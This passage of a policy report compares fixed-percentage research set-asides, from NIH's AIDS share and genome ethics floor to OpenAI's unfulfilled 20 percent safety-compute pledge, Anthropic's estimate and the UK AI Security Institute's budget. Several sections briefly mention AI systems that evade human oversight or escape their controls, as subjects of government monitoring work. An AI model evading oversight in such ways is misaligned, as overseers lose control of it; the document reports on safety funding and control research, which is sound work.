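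Eisinger (2015), in *Update on the Office of AIDS Research*, set out how the office would apply these priorities. A vaccine trial was high priority. A study of drug addiction could be medium priority if HIV was a meaningful part of it. Research on malaria or herpes that did not address HIV was low priority, and so was a study of sexual behaviour that merely mentioned HIV as one possible consequence. Low-priority projects would lose their AIDS money when they came up for renewal. The ranking was not a measure of scientific merit, so these projects could still compete for NIH's other funds.

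The office also set a standard rule for projects that were only partly about AIDS. If less than 10 percent of a project concerned AIDS, it got no AIDS money. Above that level, the office rounded the AIDS share up to the next quarter. For example, if 30 percent of a $1 million project concerned AIDS, $500,000 could come from the AIDS budget. This is more exact than the EU's climate tags, but it still tends to overstate the AIDS share.

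In December, Robert Eisinger, by then the office's acting director, presented the results for outside grants due for renewal in 2016. Science reported that 242 of 832, or "about 20%", were low priority. But 242 is 29 percent of 832, so the percentage or one of the counts must be wrong. Science also put the low-priority grants at $65 million, or 16 percent of the money under review. That fits its estimate that NIH could redirect more than $400 million in total if later reviews found the same proportion.

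Among the AIDS projects in NIH's own laboratories, 26 of the 56 reviewed were low priority, though they cost only $6.6 million.

The 16 percent is close to the 18 percent of nanotechnology risk spending that auditors found in the wrong category in 2006. The figures are not fully comparable, because NIH had also changed its priorities. A basic immunology grant might have ranked low in 2015 even if it was a reasonable use of AIDS money when an institute approved it. Even so, reviewers with access to the grants found that a substantial part of a protected budget was paying for work of little relevance to AIDS.

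NIH kept the $65 million in AIDS research but moved it into a common pool, and institutes competed for it with projects that matched the new priorities. The review therefore had a much better chance of changing the research than the nanotechnology audits, which were purely advisory.

Chris Beyrer, president of the International AIDS Society, supported the review but pointed out that it would be very hard for scientists who lost their grants, even though it affected only about 2 percent of the AIDS budget. Mark Harrington, head of the advocacy organisation Treatment Action Group, was also broadly supportive but worried that research on infections that often occur with HIV, such as tuberculosis, might suffer.

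### Who ended the 10 percent rule

The fixed share rested on the informal agreement between NIH and Congress, never on law. Congress renewed the agreement through yearly instructions until 2014, when it left the instruction out and so removed the political obligation. NIH then chose to stop following the rule, announcing in December 2015, at the meeting where it presented the review, that it would no longer support a fixed share.

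Neither of them abolished the separate AIDS budget. A 1993 law still required NIH to treat AIDS money as a distinct sum within its total budget, and only Congress could change that. NIH therefore kept a dedicated budget line for AIDS after it gave up the percentage set-aside.

Collins told the advisers that the argument for a fixed share was "not a defensible one", because no other disease had a fixed share. Patient groups and members of Congress had been asking why AIDS received so much more funding than heart disease or Alzheimer's disease, which killed more people. Deaths from AIDS had fallen as treatments improved, but the rule kept AIDS research's share of the budget the same.

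Treatment Action Group (2016) called the change alarming. It feared for the research that had produced treatments and new forms of prevention over the previous 30 years, and listed the loss of the 10 percent among several threats to AIDS funding. According to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Less funding for AIDS*, a diagnosis was almost a death sentence when NIH and Congress agreed on the share, and patients typically survived for less than a year.

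Public research had helped to make AIDS treatable, as the advocates said, but this is better evidence for the value of the spending than for the value of the rule, since AIDS research had reached almost a tenth of the NIH budget before the rule could have had much effect. The rule then protected that level for two decades, though nobody can say how much NIH would have spent without it.

Collins's comparison with other diseases is not decisive either. HIV may have justified a special rule because it was still infecting some two million people a year worldwide. Death counts also reveal little about what the next research dollar could achieve. Research on a disease that kills fewer people may still be the better investment if a vaccine is within reach. Collins had written in August that new discoveries pointed to the possibility of ending the pandemic. But this supports judging AIDS research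 on its prospects each year, which a fixed share does not do.

### AIDS research without the rule

NIH's budget began growing again just as the rule ended, rising by 6.6 percent in 2016 to $32.2 billion (NIAID, 2016). Under the old rule, AIDS research could have expected about $200 million of the increase. Collins had already said that the AIDS budget would not shift that year, and in November Maureen Goodenow, the new head of the AIDS office, warned that flat funding meant declining buying power (NIH Office of AIDS Research, *Office of AIDS Research Advisory Council Forty-Third Meeting*, 2016).

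NIH's budget then grew by 3 to 9 percent every year until 2023 and was roughly flat afterwards. AIDS research received little of this growth.

| | NIH budget ($ billion) | AIDS research ($ billion) | AIDS share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015, when the rule ended | about 30 | about 3.0 | 10% |
| 2025 | 47.0 | 3.29 | 7.0% |
| 2026, proposed by the White House | 27.9 | 1.91 | 6.8% |
| 2026, passed by Congress | 47.5 | 3.29 | 6.9% |

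The NIH totals for 2025 and 2026 come from the Congressional Research Service. The AIDS figures come from the NIH Office of AIDS Research's *Congressional Justification FY 2027* (2026) and, for the White House proposal, from the office's request of the previous year. They leave out the environmental health institute, which the White House wants to move out of NIH.

Under the old 10% rule, AIDS research would have received about $4.7 billion in 2026, roughly $1.5 billion more than it did. In nominal terms, NIH still spends slightly more on AIDS than it did in 2015, but the money buys less and is a smaller share of the budget, so the decline that advocates feared has happened indirectly.

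Inflation had also eroded the AIDS budget while the rule was in force. Walensky and Auerbach reported that AIDS research lost 20 percent of its purchasing power between 2003 and 2014, because NIH's overall budget did not keep up with rising prices. By the price index that the Congressional Research Service uses, the 2026 AIDS budget has almost 40 percent less purchasing power than 10 percent of NIH's budget had in 2003. About half of that loss came before the rule ended.

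The end of the rule probably does not explain all of the rest. Congress earmarked much of the new money for particular purposes, including $100 million in 2016 for NIAID's work on antibiotic resistance. As a result, that year's increases for individual institutes ranged from 3.9 to 33.4 percent. To keep AIDS at 10 percent, NIH would have had to take money from research without earmarks. Congress might also have approved smaller increases if a tenth of each had gone to AIDS. The rule and the growth of the AIDS budget may both have ended because AIDS had lost political priority to other diseases.

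AIDS research still faced proposals for large cuts despite having a separate budget line, but the line made those proposals easy to see. For 2026 the White House proposed cutting AIDS research by 42 percent, about the same as its proposed cut to NIH as a whole. Congress rejected both cuts. For 2027 the White House proposed $2.69 billion for AIDS research, 18 percent less than in 2026, with most of the cut falling on NIAID.

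After the fixed share ended, the office continued to move money within the AIDS budget. By April 2026 it had transferred about $61 million, a little under 2 percent, to priorities such as ageing with HIV and getting proven treatments to more people, according to the NIH Office of AIDS Research's *Highlights* (2026).

NIH is also ending the separate application dates for AIDS projects, which it set early in the epidemic so that they would get money sooner. UCSF's *NIH Removes AIDS-Specific Application Due Dates* explains that these dates no longer give applicants a clear advantage but create a lot of administrative work. From 2027, AIDS applications will follow the standard timetable.

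### The floor for genome ethics

Congress wrote the percentage for genome ethics into law in 1993. Title 42 of the U.S. Code requires what is now the National Human Genome Research Institute to make available "not less than 5 percent" of its research budget for proposals on the ethical and legal issues of the genome project, including patents. NIH cannot drop this share unless Congress changes the law, whereas it could drop the AIDS share once Congress stopped asking for it.

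The law also waives the 5 percent floor in any year when the institute's director certifies to two committees of Congress that too few ethics proposals meet NIH's review requirements. The institutes that had to use up their AIDS money had no such exception.

However, the exception is crude because it suspends the whole floor instead of lowering it to the amount that good proposals could use. A director with enough strong proposals to spend 4 percent would have no legal duty to spend it. A director might also be reluctant to tell Congress that the programme had failed to attract enough good research, and accept weaker proposals instead.

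The money pays for what NIH calls research on ethical, legal and social implications, or ELSI. A programme report on ELSIhub, a website for this field, lists subjects such as the safe use of genetic information, the relation between genetics and race, the genetics of normal traits, and the ethical limits of genetic research. A laboratory whose success depended on sequencing more genes would have little reason to study these subjects.

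The obvious objection is that such a programme is separate from the laboratories. A legal scholar can spend three years studying genetic privacy without any laboratory changing how it collects DNA, and the law does not require laboratories to respond to the work. The EU's experts on responsible research often had the same problem.

Keeping ethicists separate from laboratories also has advantages. Ethicists who depend on a laboratory for their salaries may hesitate to criticise it, and some questions, such as who may own a patent on a gene, are not specific to any one laboratory.

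The programme had some connection to the institute's scientific plans. One of the main parts of the institute's new vision for genome research, published in the early 2000s, was almost entirely about ELSI subjects. In January 2004 the programme rewrote its calls for research proposals to include the new questions. This is evidence that ethics had a place in the institute's strategy. It is much weaker evidence of influence on laboratories or legislation, because a question can appear in a strategy and a call for proposals without anyone acting on the answer.

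The floor does little to close that gap. It requires the director to make money available for proposals, and Congress can check whether the director has done so. But an institute could meet the requirement every year by funding good studies that no policymaker or laboratory ever used.

The 5 percent requirement also applies to only one institute. If the cancer institute sequences the genomes of thousands of patients, this law does not require it to spend anything on the ethics of doing so. As genetics spreads through medicine, the requirement may cover a smaller share of the work that raises these ethical questions.

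### Why a percentage drifts away from the need

Between 1998 and 2003, NIH's budget doubled to $27.2 billion. If the AIDS share stayed near a tenth, annual funding for AIDS research rose by about $1.4 billion without anyone having to show that it needed twice as much. NIH's budget then stagnated, and AIDS research lost a fifth of its purchasing power even as new scientific opportunities appeared. In both periods, AIDS funding depended on Congress's support for medical research in general.

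AI budgets could produce even larger swings. If a government bought a large supercomputer and counted it as AI research, the funding from a 5 percent safety share might double in a year, but the number of people able to do safety research would not. When the purchase was complete, the safety budget would fall, just as the newly hired researchers were becoming useful.

A fixed share is hardest to spend well when the money expires quickly. Most of NIH's funds are available for only one year, so an institute that is short of good proposals has little time to wait for better ones. If the money lasted longer, institutes would be less tempted to relabel other work to fill the share.

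A percentage set-aside can also continue after its original purpose has faded. Under another provision, the US health department can take a small share of its health agencies' budgets to evaluate their programmes. The permanent law limits this share to 1 percent, but since 2010 Congress has allowed up to 2.5 percent through its yearly spending acts. Although the provision's name still refers to evaluation, Congress now uses the money to fund particular agencies. A large part goes to NIH's institute for general medical sciences, which supports basic biology.

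Congress tried an alternative to percentages in the 21st Century Cures Act. The act listed the dollar amount for each of several research initiatives, year by year, from 2017 to 2026, which gives each initiative an end date. NIH may spend the money only on those initiatives, but it can keep the money until it is needed, which removes the rush to spend.

But a schedule written ten years ahead can match need as poorly as a percentage. The act's funding for brain research and precision medicine, which tailors treatment to individual patients, peaked at $869 million in 2023 and was due to fall to $127 million in 2025. Congress followed the schedule that year, and the two initiatives received $280 million less under the act than in 2024.

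## OpenAI's promise of 20 percent of its computing power for safety

In July 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, promised 20 percent of its computing power to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and announced a new team, called Superalignment, to do the work. Nobody outside the company could check that percentage, whereas anyone could check NIH's 10 percent for AIDS in the budget that Congress published every year. Computing power, or compute, is scarce at an AI company because researchers need huge numbers of specialised chips to train and test models, and the same chips can serve paying customers.

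OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team that aimed to solve the core technical problems of alignment within four years. The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run it at vast scale. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment.

### What 20 percent meant

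OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". This most naturally means a fifth of the chips that OpenAI had bought or ordered by July 2023. The South China Morning Post left out "to date", so its readers could easily have thought that the promise covered everything OpenAI would acquire by 2027.

A person familiar with the team's work told Fortune that OpenAI also never explained whether it meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent at first and most of the total in the fourth year (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*).

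These differences are large because OpenAI was growing so quickly. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI's data centre capacity roughly tripled each year between 2023 and 2025. Suppose OpenAI's chips in July 2023 could do 100 units of computing a year, and its total then tripled every year.

| | OpenAI's total compute | Safety keeps a fifth of the 2023 chips | Safety gets 20 units, spread over four years |
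|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 100 | 20 (20%) | 5 (5%) |
| Year 2 | 300 | 20 (6.7%) | 5 (1.7%) |
| Year 3 | 900 | 20 (2.2%) | 5 (0.6%) |
| Year 4 | 2,700 | 20 (0.7%) | 5 (0.2%) |
| All four years | 4,000 | 80 (2%) | 20 (0.5%) |

A fifth of all the computing power OpenAI used over the four years would have been 800 units, forty times the smallest amount in the table, 20 units. OpenAI could have delivered only those 20 units and still argued that it had kept its promise.

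OpenAI also did not make clear who would receive the compute. It pledged the compute to the problem of aligning superintelligence, called the new team its main bet, and expected "many teams" to contribute. It described its work on the safety of existing models as separate, but gave no rule for telling the two apart. Work by other teams could therefore have counted towards the 20 percent.

### Ten months of refused requests

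Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. In effect, OpenAI had announced a dedicated budget without protecting it, since the team got a much smaller amount through the company's ordinary allocation, which managers revised every quarter. The team's researchers could ask for extra chips between these reviews, but senior managers routinely refused.

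The team did publish some research, including experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one. One of Kahn's sources said the team had to give up more ambitious ideas because it lacked compute.

Five sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then had to take him back. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. Either way, a team with a real claim to a fifth of the chips would not have depended so much on one person's standing with management.

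Sutskever's departure became public in May 2024, and Leike resigned two days later. Leike wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes "struggling for compute", and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded the team and told its roughly 25 remaining members that they would move to other jobs in the company. It said it would integrate their work across its research.

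OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about the missing compute. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, replied publicly to Leike, thanking him and calling for rigorous testing and "harmony of safety and capabilities". According to Kahn, they wanted more emphasis on testing models under development than on theories for controlling future ones. That is a reasonable case for mainstreaming, but they did not say whether OpenAI had delivered the 20 percent.

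Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. Their account is still fairly strong evidence, because there were six of them and Leike described the same shortage under his own name. It is harder to prove that OpenAI broke its promise. More than three of the four years remained, and under the 5 percent reading the team was never due 20 percent in its first year. The promise was so vague that it was almost impossible to break, so it gave almost no assurance to the people who relied on it.

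OpenAI also supported safety research elsewhere after 2024, joining the coalition behind Britain's Alignment Project in February 2026. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) collects outside estimates of OpenAI's compute spending, which put research and development at about three quarters of the total in 2024 and about half in 2025. These figures include safety research but do not list it separately.

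### Six percent at Anthropic

OpenAI's rival Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an estimate in September 2026 that safety work used about 6 percent of its research compute between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Gan notes that the estimate depends on "best-effort" labels. It also covers only one week, and a week in which the company trains a large new model could give a very different result.

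Anthropic's 6 percent may well have been a larger commitment than OpenAI's 20 percent as a share of total compute, because it is measured against current research compute, while OpenAI's was measured against a fixed and ageing stock. If research took 70 percent of Anthropic's compute, safety received about 4 percent of the total. In the table above, a fifth of OpenAI's 2023 chips would by then have made up 0.7 percent of its total.

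Compute is also an incomplete measure of effort. Anthropic pointed out that safety research usually needs less compute than training the most advanced models, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Fifty people who study how a small model reasons may use less compute in a year than one training run uses in a day. A company could therefore have a fifth of its researchers working on safety and still report that safety uses a small share of its compute.

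Publications are easier to count. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used a language model to classify the titles of publications from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and compared the results. Its author considered the measurement accurate but doubted that it had much to do with what people want to know. The samples were very different, with 59 blog posts from OpenAI over nine years and 233 papers from Google DeepMind since 2023. A count of titles also misses unpublished work, which probably includes much of the most expensive capability research.

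Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company and monitor figures like these, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Such access can fall short of a public audit, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows. METR, an independent evaluation group, examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. It saw a great deal of internal evidence and could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement in a way that readers of the US nanotechnology audits did not.

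### When safety should get compute, and at whose expense

Neither OpenAI's 20 percent nor Anthropic's 6 percent came with a public calculation of how much computing power safety research needed. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has modelled that decision. In the model, a company divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers, and a regulator tries to minimise the chance of a catastrophe. The regulator can reduce service to customers only by a limited amount, and can delay new capabilities by no more than 12 months, because a longer delay might let a rival overtake the company.

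The model covers a period in which AI speeds up its own development, starting when it can automate coding and ending when it outperforms the best human experts. At full speed this takes 18 months, with 50 percent of compute going to capability research, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers. The danger at any moment is

danger per month = (*h* + *k* × speed of progress) × e^(−*S*)

where *h* is the risk from having a model this capable at all, *k* is the risk from each further gain in capability, and *S* is what safety researchers have learned so far. Slower progress gives them more time to learn before each new capability arrives, but it also leaves the world exposed for longer at each stage.

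Gan assumes that half of all safety learning happens without dedicated compute, for instance by watching how customers use existing models. The other half has diminishing returns:

rate of learning = ½ + ½ × √(safety's share ÷ 5%)

Doubling safety's share to 10 percent therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

Gan starts from a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, taken from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that proposed ways to slow AI development in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *How to pace the US frontier* (2026). If customers give up enough compute to raise safety's share to a constant 14.8 percent, the risk falls to 58 percent. If the company instead devotes more compute to safety early and less later, with the same total loss to customers, the risk falls to 51 percent. The second plan starts with more than a third of all compute on safety and returns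 to 5 percent halfway through the rise in capability.

Using the compute early works better because whatever researchers learn reduces the danger in every later month. It also takes less from customers, since the company has fewer chips then and weaker models to run on them. By this reasoning, the worst reading of OpenAI's promise left most of the compute until the fourth year. A fifth of the 2023 chips would at least have given safety its largest share at the start, although in the table that share soon falls below Gan's 5 percent minimum.

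Who should give up compute for safety depends on whether customers can use the chips that are freed when the period ends and capability research stops. If customers can use all of them, every month of delay hurts customers a lot, so it does less harm to take the compute from customers now and leave capability research at full speed. If customers cannot use the extra chips, delay hurts them little, and capability research should give up compute as well. In Gan's main case, the answer changes when customers' eventual share is 63.5 percent.

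The answer also changes if capability research already takes more than about 64 percent of compute. Anthropic's 2026 filing for its share sale implies that at least 73 percent of its compute spending did not go to serving paying customers. Gan concludes from this figure that extra safety work should come at the expense of capability research. But the 73 percent includes compute for free users and the company's internal use of its models, so the research share could be below 64 percent.

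Another result gives set-asides some support. In the main cases, a regulator who has to fix a constant share before knowing how productive safety research will be loses less than 0.3 percentage points of risk reduction compared with one who knows in advance. With the same limit on lost services, the loss rises to as much as 5.9 points if safety research also makes models more capable. Safety research then delays progress less than expected, so the regulator could have set a higher share.

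The risk percentages depend heavily on the model's assumptions. Gan chose the risk functions to match the forecasters' example and did not estimate them from data. In most of the calculations, the danger also ends when the 18-month period does. If it continues at full strength, a constant 14.5 percent for safety leaves the chance of catastrophe above 99 percent. The case for spending early is more robust, because it requires only that safety knowledge stays useful and does not become much easier to gain later. But in the model, extra compute produces knowledge at once, whereas a new safety programme would first have to hire people who could use the compute.

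### Accounts that could support a percentage

Gan's regulator can see how the company uses its chips and can enforce the division. Companies are far from keeping the records this would require. In its filing, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool", which it plans as a whole rather than by type of work. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord that provides for independent auditors and oversight by a board committee but reserves no compute for safety research.

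Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose the kind of accounts that OpenAI's promise lacked. A company would log every job with its owner, the type of chip and the hours used, convert different chips to a common unit, and classify each job. It might publish the totals every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not class as capability research. An outside auditor would check the figures. Dean and Larsen also want the company to face legal penalties for false reporting, a risk OpenAI did not take on when it made its promise in a blog post.

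In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) defend counting any work that improves capabilities as capability research, even if it also improves safety, because companies under a limit would have a reason to relabel it as safety research. This rule is much stricter than the EU's climate tags, which gave partial credit to projects with several aims. Useful safety work inside a general project would not count towards a safety quota, so a manager who had to meet one might prefer separate projects even where combined ones were better.

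Even careful accounts of compute use may be too imprecise for a small quota. Dean and Larsen think extra checks could limit the error to about 6 percent when companies try to cheat. In their illustrative accounts, research that does not advance capabilities takes only 4 percent of compute. If the 6 percent refers to total compute, the possible error is larger than the whole amount a safety quota would protect.

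### What a government can do that OpenAI did not

A government has some advantages over OpenAI. Its legislature publishes what it appropriates, and its auditors can demand grant files and publish from them without the agency's permission. OpenAI's managers could reduce the team's compute at any quarterly review without telling anyone. But these advantages help only if the government's budget contains a line for safety. The EU's auditors, for example, had full legal powers but could not establish how much the EU spent on gender equality.

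Who allocates the resources also matters. NIH's AIDS office decided how much each institute received for AIDS research, while the Superalignment team had to ask for computing power from executives who were also responsible for the rest of OpenAI's research. A public safety programme would be in the same weak position if its director had to ask the head of a general AI programme for chips every few months.

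Any promise of a percentage has to define the total from which the share is taken. A government that offers safety researchers "10 percent of the national AI supercomputer" should say whether that includes chips it adds later, whether it means the machine's capacity or the hours that researchers use, and whether the share applies every quarter or only on average over several years. If the share covers later chips, the computing power for safety research will grow with the machine, but it will also be subject to the sudden swings that affect any percentage rule. A fixed number of chip-hours is easier to plan around, but like a fifth of OpenAI's 2023 chips, it can become a tiny share of the total within a few years.

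## The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute is the clearest national example of a dedicated budget line for AI safety. The government funds it with a sum of money instead of a percentage, which avoids having to define what the percentage applies to. In April 2023 the government announced £100 million for a taskforce on the most advanced AI models. It turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute that November and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute has a far larger budget than its American counterpart.

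In *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute*, the junior minister Clark (2025) told Parliament that the AI Security Institute's purpose is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI and to develop ways of reducing them. The institute began as part of the government's science department, not as an independent body.

### The annual budget

In June 2025 the government's Spending Review, which sets departments' budgets several years ahead, gave the institute £240 million. This was part of £2 billion for the government's plan to develop and adopt AI, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Highways Magazine reported that the £2 billion covers the four financial years from 2026-27 to 2029-30. If the institute's share is spread evenly over those years, it comes to £60 million a year.

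The government announced an additional £120 million for the AI Security Institute on 24 October 2026, in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The Chancellor, John Healey, included it in the Budget four days later. The Treasury's entry for the institute does not state how many years the money covers. Stan (2026), in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*, listed £23 million "over three years" for a new AI Economics Institute, but gave no period for the AI Security Institute's money. Any estimate of the AI Security Institute's new annual budget therefore depends on how many years the £120 million is assumed to cover.

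| If the £120 million covers | Extra per year | Annual budget |
|---|---|---|
| 2027-28 only | £120 million | £180 million, then £60 million again |
| 2027-28 to 2029-30 | £40 million | £100 million |
| 2026-27 to 2029-30 | £30 million | £90 million |

The new money seems most likely to cover three years, because it would then run out at the same time as the existing settlement. Spending it all in one year would triple the budget, but few specialists would leave a permanent job for a post that might last only 12 months.

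### How much of the October package is for AI safety

The institute's money was part of a package worth more than £700 million "for AI safety and British tech firms", according to *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026). The security items Koopman listed add up to £479 million.

| Item | £ million | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | 165 | Detecting biological threats with AI, and developing medical defences |
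| AI Security Institute | 120 | Testing AI systems, research and technical standards |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | 70 | Finding weaknesses in critical infrastructure with AI tools |
| National Cyber Shield | 60 | Using AI to defend against cyber attacks |
| National Agentic Security Unit | 40 | Detecting AI systems that escape their controls, and responding to incidents |
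| Cyber security in public services | 24 | Protecting hospitals, schools and local authorities |

Much of this money is for using AI to improve security, much like the nanotechnology projects for cleaning up soil that US auditors identified. Epidemics and hackers would exist without AI, although AI has made both more dangerous. Only the institute and the agentic unit deal mainly with the risks of AI systems themselves, and together they receive £160 million, a third of the security money. The unit looks more like an emergency service than a research programme, so the institute's £120 million, a quarter of the total, is the part that most clearly pays for AI safety research.

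A reader can sort these items in a few minutes because each has its own name and amount. The US auditors had to go through 119 projects to do the same for nanotechnology. But the Treasury did not divide the institute's £120 million between testing, research and standards, so it is harder to tell how the institute uses the money than how much it receives.

### Testing, research and grants

The institute tests new AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a chemical weapon or break into a computer network. It has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and has access agreements with the major developers, according to the annual report of its parent department, DSIT. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release (Westminster Brief,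 *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). By October it was evaluating the next generation of models, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

The institute also publishes Inspect, free software for running such tests, so part of its budget helps evaluators elsewhere. In March, the AI minister told Parliament that the institute's own researchers study the abilities a model would need to evade human control and how prone models are to act against people's intentions (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

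The institute has just over 100 technical staff. Even if each cost £200,000 a year, they would use only about a third of a £60 million budget. The rest can pay for computing power, other employees, contracts and grants. In one tender, *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*, DSIT sought an outside organisation to help with research and testing. The institute also runs a £5 million Challenge Fund, which the UK government set up to give outside researchers up to £200,000 per project. The fund is large enough for at least 25 grants.

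Some of the institute's newer duties fall outside research. It is helping the National Cyber Security Centre work out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which can carry out complex tasks with little supervision. Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, also promised it a significant role in technical standards. Researchers who know how agents fail should be good at both jobs. But an incident has to take priority over a long experiment, which can be postponed, so other duties can also dilute research at a dedicated institute.

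### Whether researchers could use more money

A safety budget can grow faster than the number of people able to spend it well. The best British evidence on this comes from the Alignment Project, the institute's fund for outside research. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reported more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, less than 7.5 percent of the applications.

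At the average grant of about £450,000, funding 800 projects would have cost £360 million, as much as the institute's two allocations put together. The number of applications is weak evidence that the field could absorb more than ten times as much money, because a new fund offering up to £1 million will attract many weak or barely relevant proposals, which the first stage of selection was meant to remove. Some rejected teams may also have found money elsewhere.

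The 41 shortlisted teams that got nothing are a better guide to unused capacity. Funding them all at the average amount would have cost about £18 million more. Some probably failed on quality, while some good proposals may have missed the shortlist because money was limited. Estimating the unused capacity requires knowing how many proposals the reviewers considered good enough to fund and how much those teams asked for.

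The fund's growth also suggests that good proposals were waiting for money. It launched in July 2025 with just over £15 million, which would have paid for about 33 projects of average size. New partners then raised the total to £27 million, and the institute found 60 projects it was willing to support. The reviewers may instead have lowered their standards, but that is less plausible because more than 700 applicants still received no funding.

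Some of the capacity came from outside AI safety. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are economists who study incentives and information, and they are now applying that work to the control of AI. Established researchers can move into safety much faster than a university can train new ones, but they may bring their old projects with them. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are developing a method that makes AI training more predictable, which a general AI programme might well have funded. It counts as safety research because they plan to test whether this predictability helps to steer a model towards aligned behaviour.

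Capacity also depends on whether people expect the money to continue. The second grant round the government had promised for summer 2026 is now unlikely to open that year, although the UK AI Security Institute expects to offer other academic grants. A professor can set an unsuccessful proposal aside for a year, but a junior researcher whose salary depends on it has to find another job. The October money could pay for a second round several times over, but the Treasury linked it to testing, research and standards and did not mention grants to outsiders.

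### From Safety to Security

Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, announced the institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. In *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) told Parliament that the name better reflected the team's long-held priorities, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would also get a new criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office.

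In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The department would handle these subjects through other programmes, including a competition for ways to reduce discrimination by AI systems. Kyle named the programmes but not their budgets, so the letter does not show whether research on bias gained or lost funding.

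The institute continued to study the danger of a model acting against its developers' wishes, although its new name could have meant a focus only on criminals and hostile states. Kyle's statement explicitly included risks "from the models themselves", and the Alignment Project started five months later. In October 2026 the government was considering how to protect hospitals and utilities against AI systems that evade human oversight.

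Under a narrow definition of AI safety, then, the institute kept its purpose and gained work on crime. If AI safety also includes social harms, as it does in *What Is AI Safety?*, the institute's remit became narrower. Either way, Kyle could change the remit with an announcement and a letter, and the institute received its £240 million four months later. The minister could still decide what the money was for, even though the budget line protected the amount.

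One advantage of this freedom is that the institute could take up the risks of AI agents without waiting for a new law. In the United States, Congress wrote the subject of the genome ethics programme into the same law as its 5 percent share, so a cabinet secretary could not have dropped it. Alignment research in Britain has no such protection, and has continued so far because successive ministers have wanted it.

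### The general research budgets

Most public money for AI research in Britain goes through other bodies. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the largest public research funder, has committed £1.6 billion to AI from 2026 to 2030, its biggest single area of investment, according to a government release on UKPOL. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which backs ambitious and risky projects across science and technology, received at least £1 billion in the 2025 Spending Review, as the law firm Pinsent Masons reported.

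UKRI would have to spend 15 percent of its AI money on safety to match the institute's original £240 million, and 22.5 percent to match the total of £360 million. In the other cases, general programmes rarely gave such a large share to a priority that brought them little benefit. The EU's whole science-and-society budget was 0.6 percent of its research programme.

Neither UKRI's £1.6 billion nor ARIA's £1 billion is broken down into safety and other work, so these totals don't show how close either body comes. ARIA funds some safety research. In 2024 it launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme to find mathematical guarantees of how AI systems will behave. UKRI's examples of useful AI include a system that detects railway faults and software that helps analyse brain scans. A missed railway fault is also a safety failure, and the engineers who build the detector are better placed to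 prevent it than a government institute that tests chatbots. Their work may never be counted as safety spending.

A dedicated institute could lead other funders to treat safety as its job and withdraw. ARIA started its programme after the institute was set up, and both ARIA and UKRI contributed to the Alignment Project, so the institute did not drive them out altogether, and it gave them an easy way to take part. It is less clear how much of their contribution was new effort. If UKRI paid for its share by funding fewer safety projects of its own, the Alignment Project's £27 million overstates the increase in safety funding. Finding out would require reading a sample of UKRI's AI grants from before and after 2023 and counting the safety research in each, as the US auditors did for nanotechnology.

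### Spending, outputs and results

The National Audit Office (2025), Britain's public auditor, reported that DSIT as a whole spent £735.5 million less than its estimate in 2024-25. The institute may have had no part in that underspend, but the gap shows that an allocation of £240 million does not guarantee £240 million of research. The auditor also gave the department's accounts for that year a clean opinion, which means that Parliament can rely on the figures but does not show whether the institute's work made any model safer.

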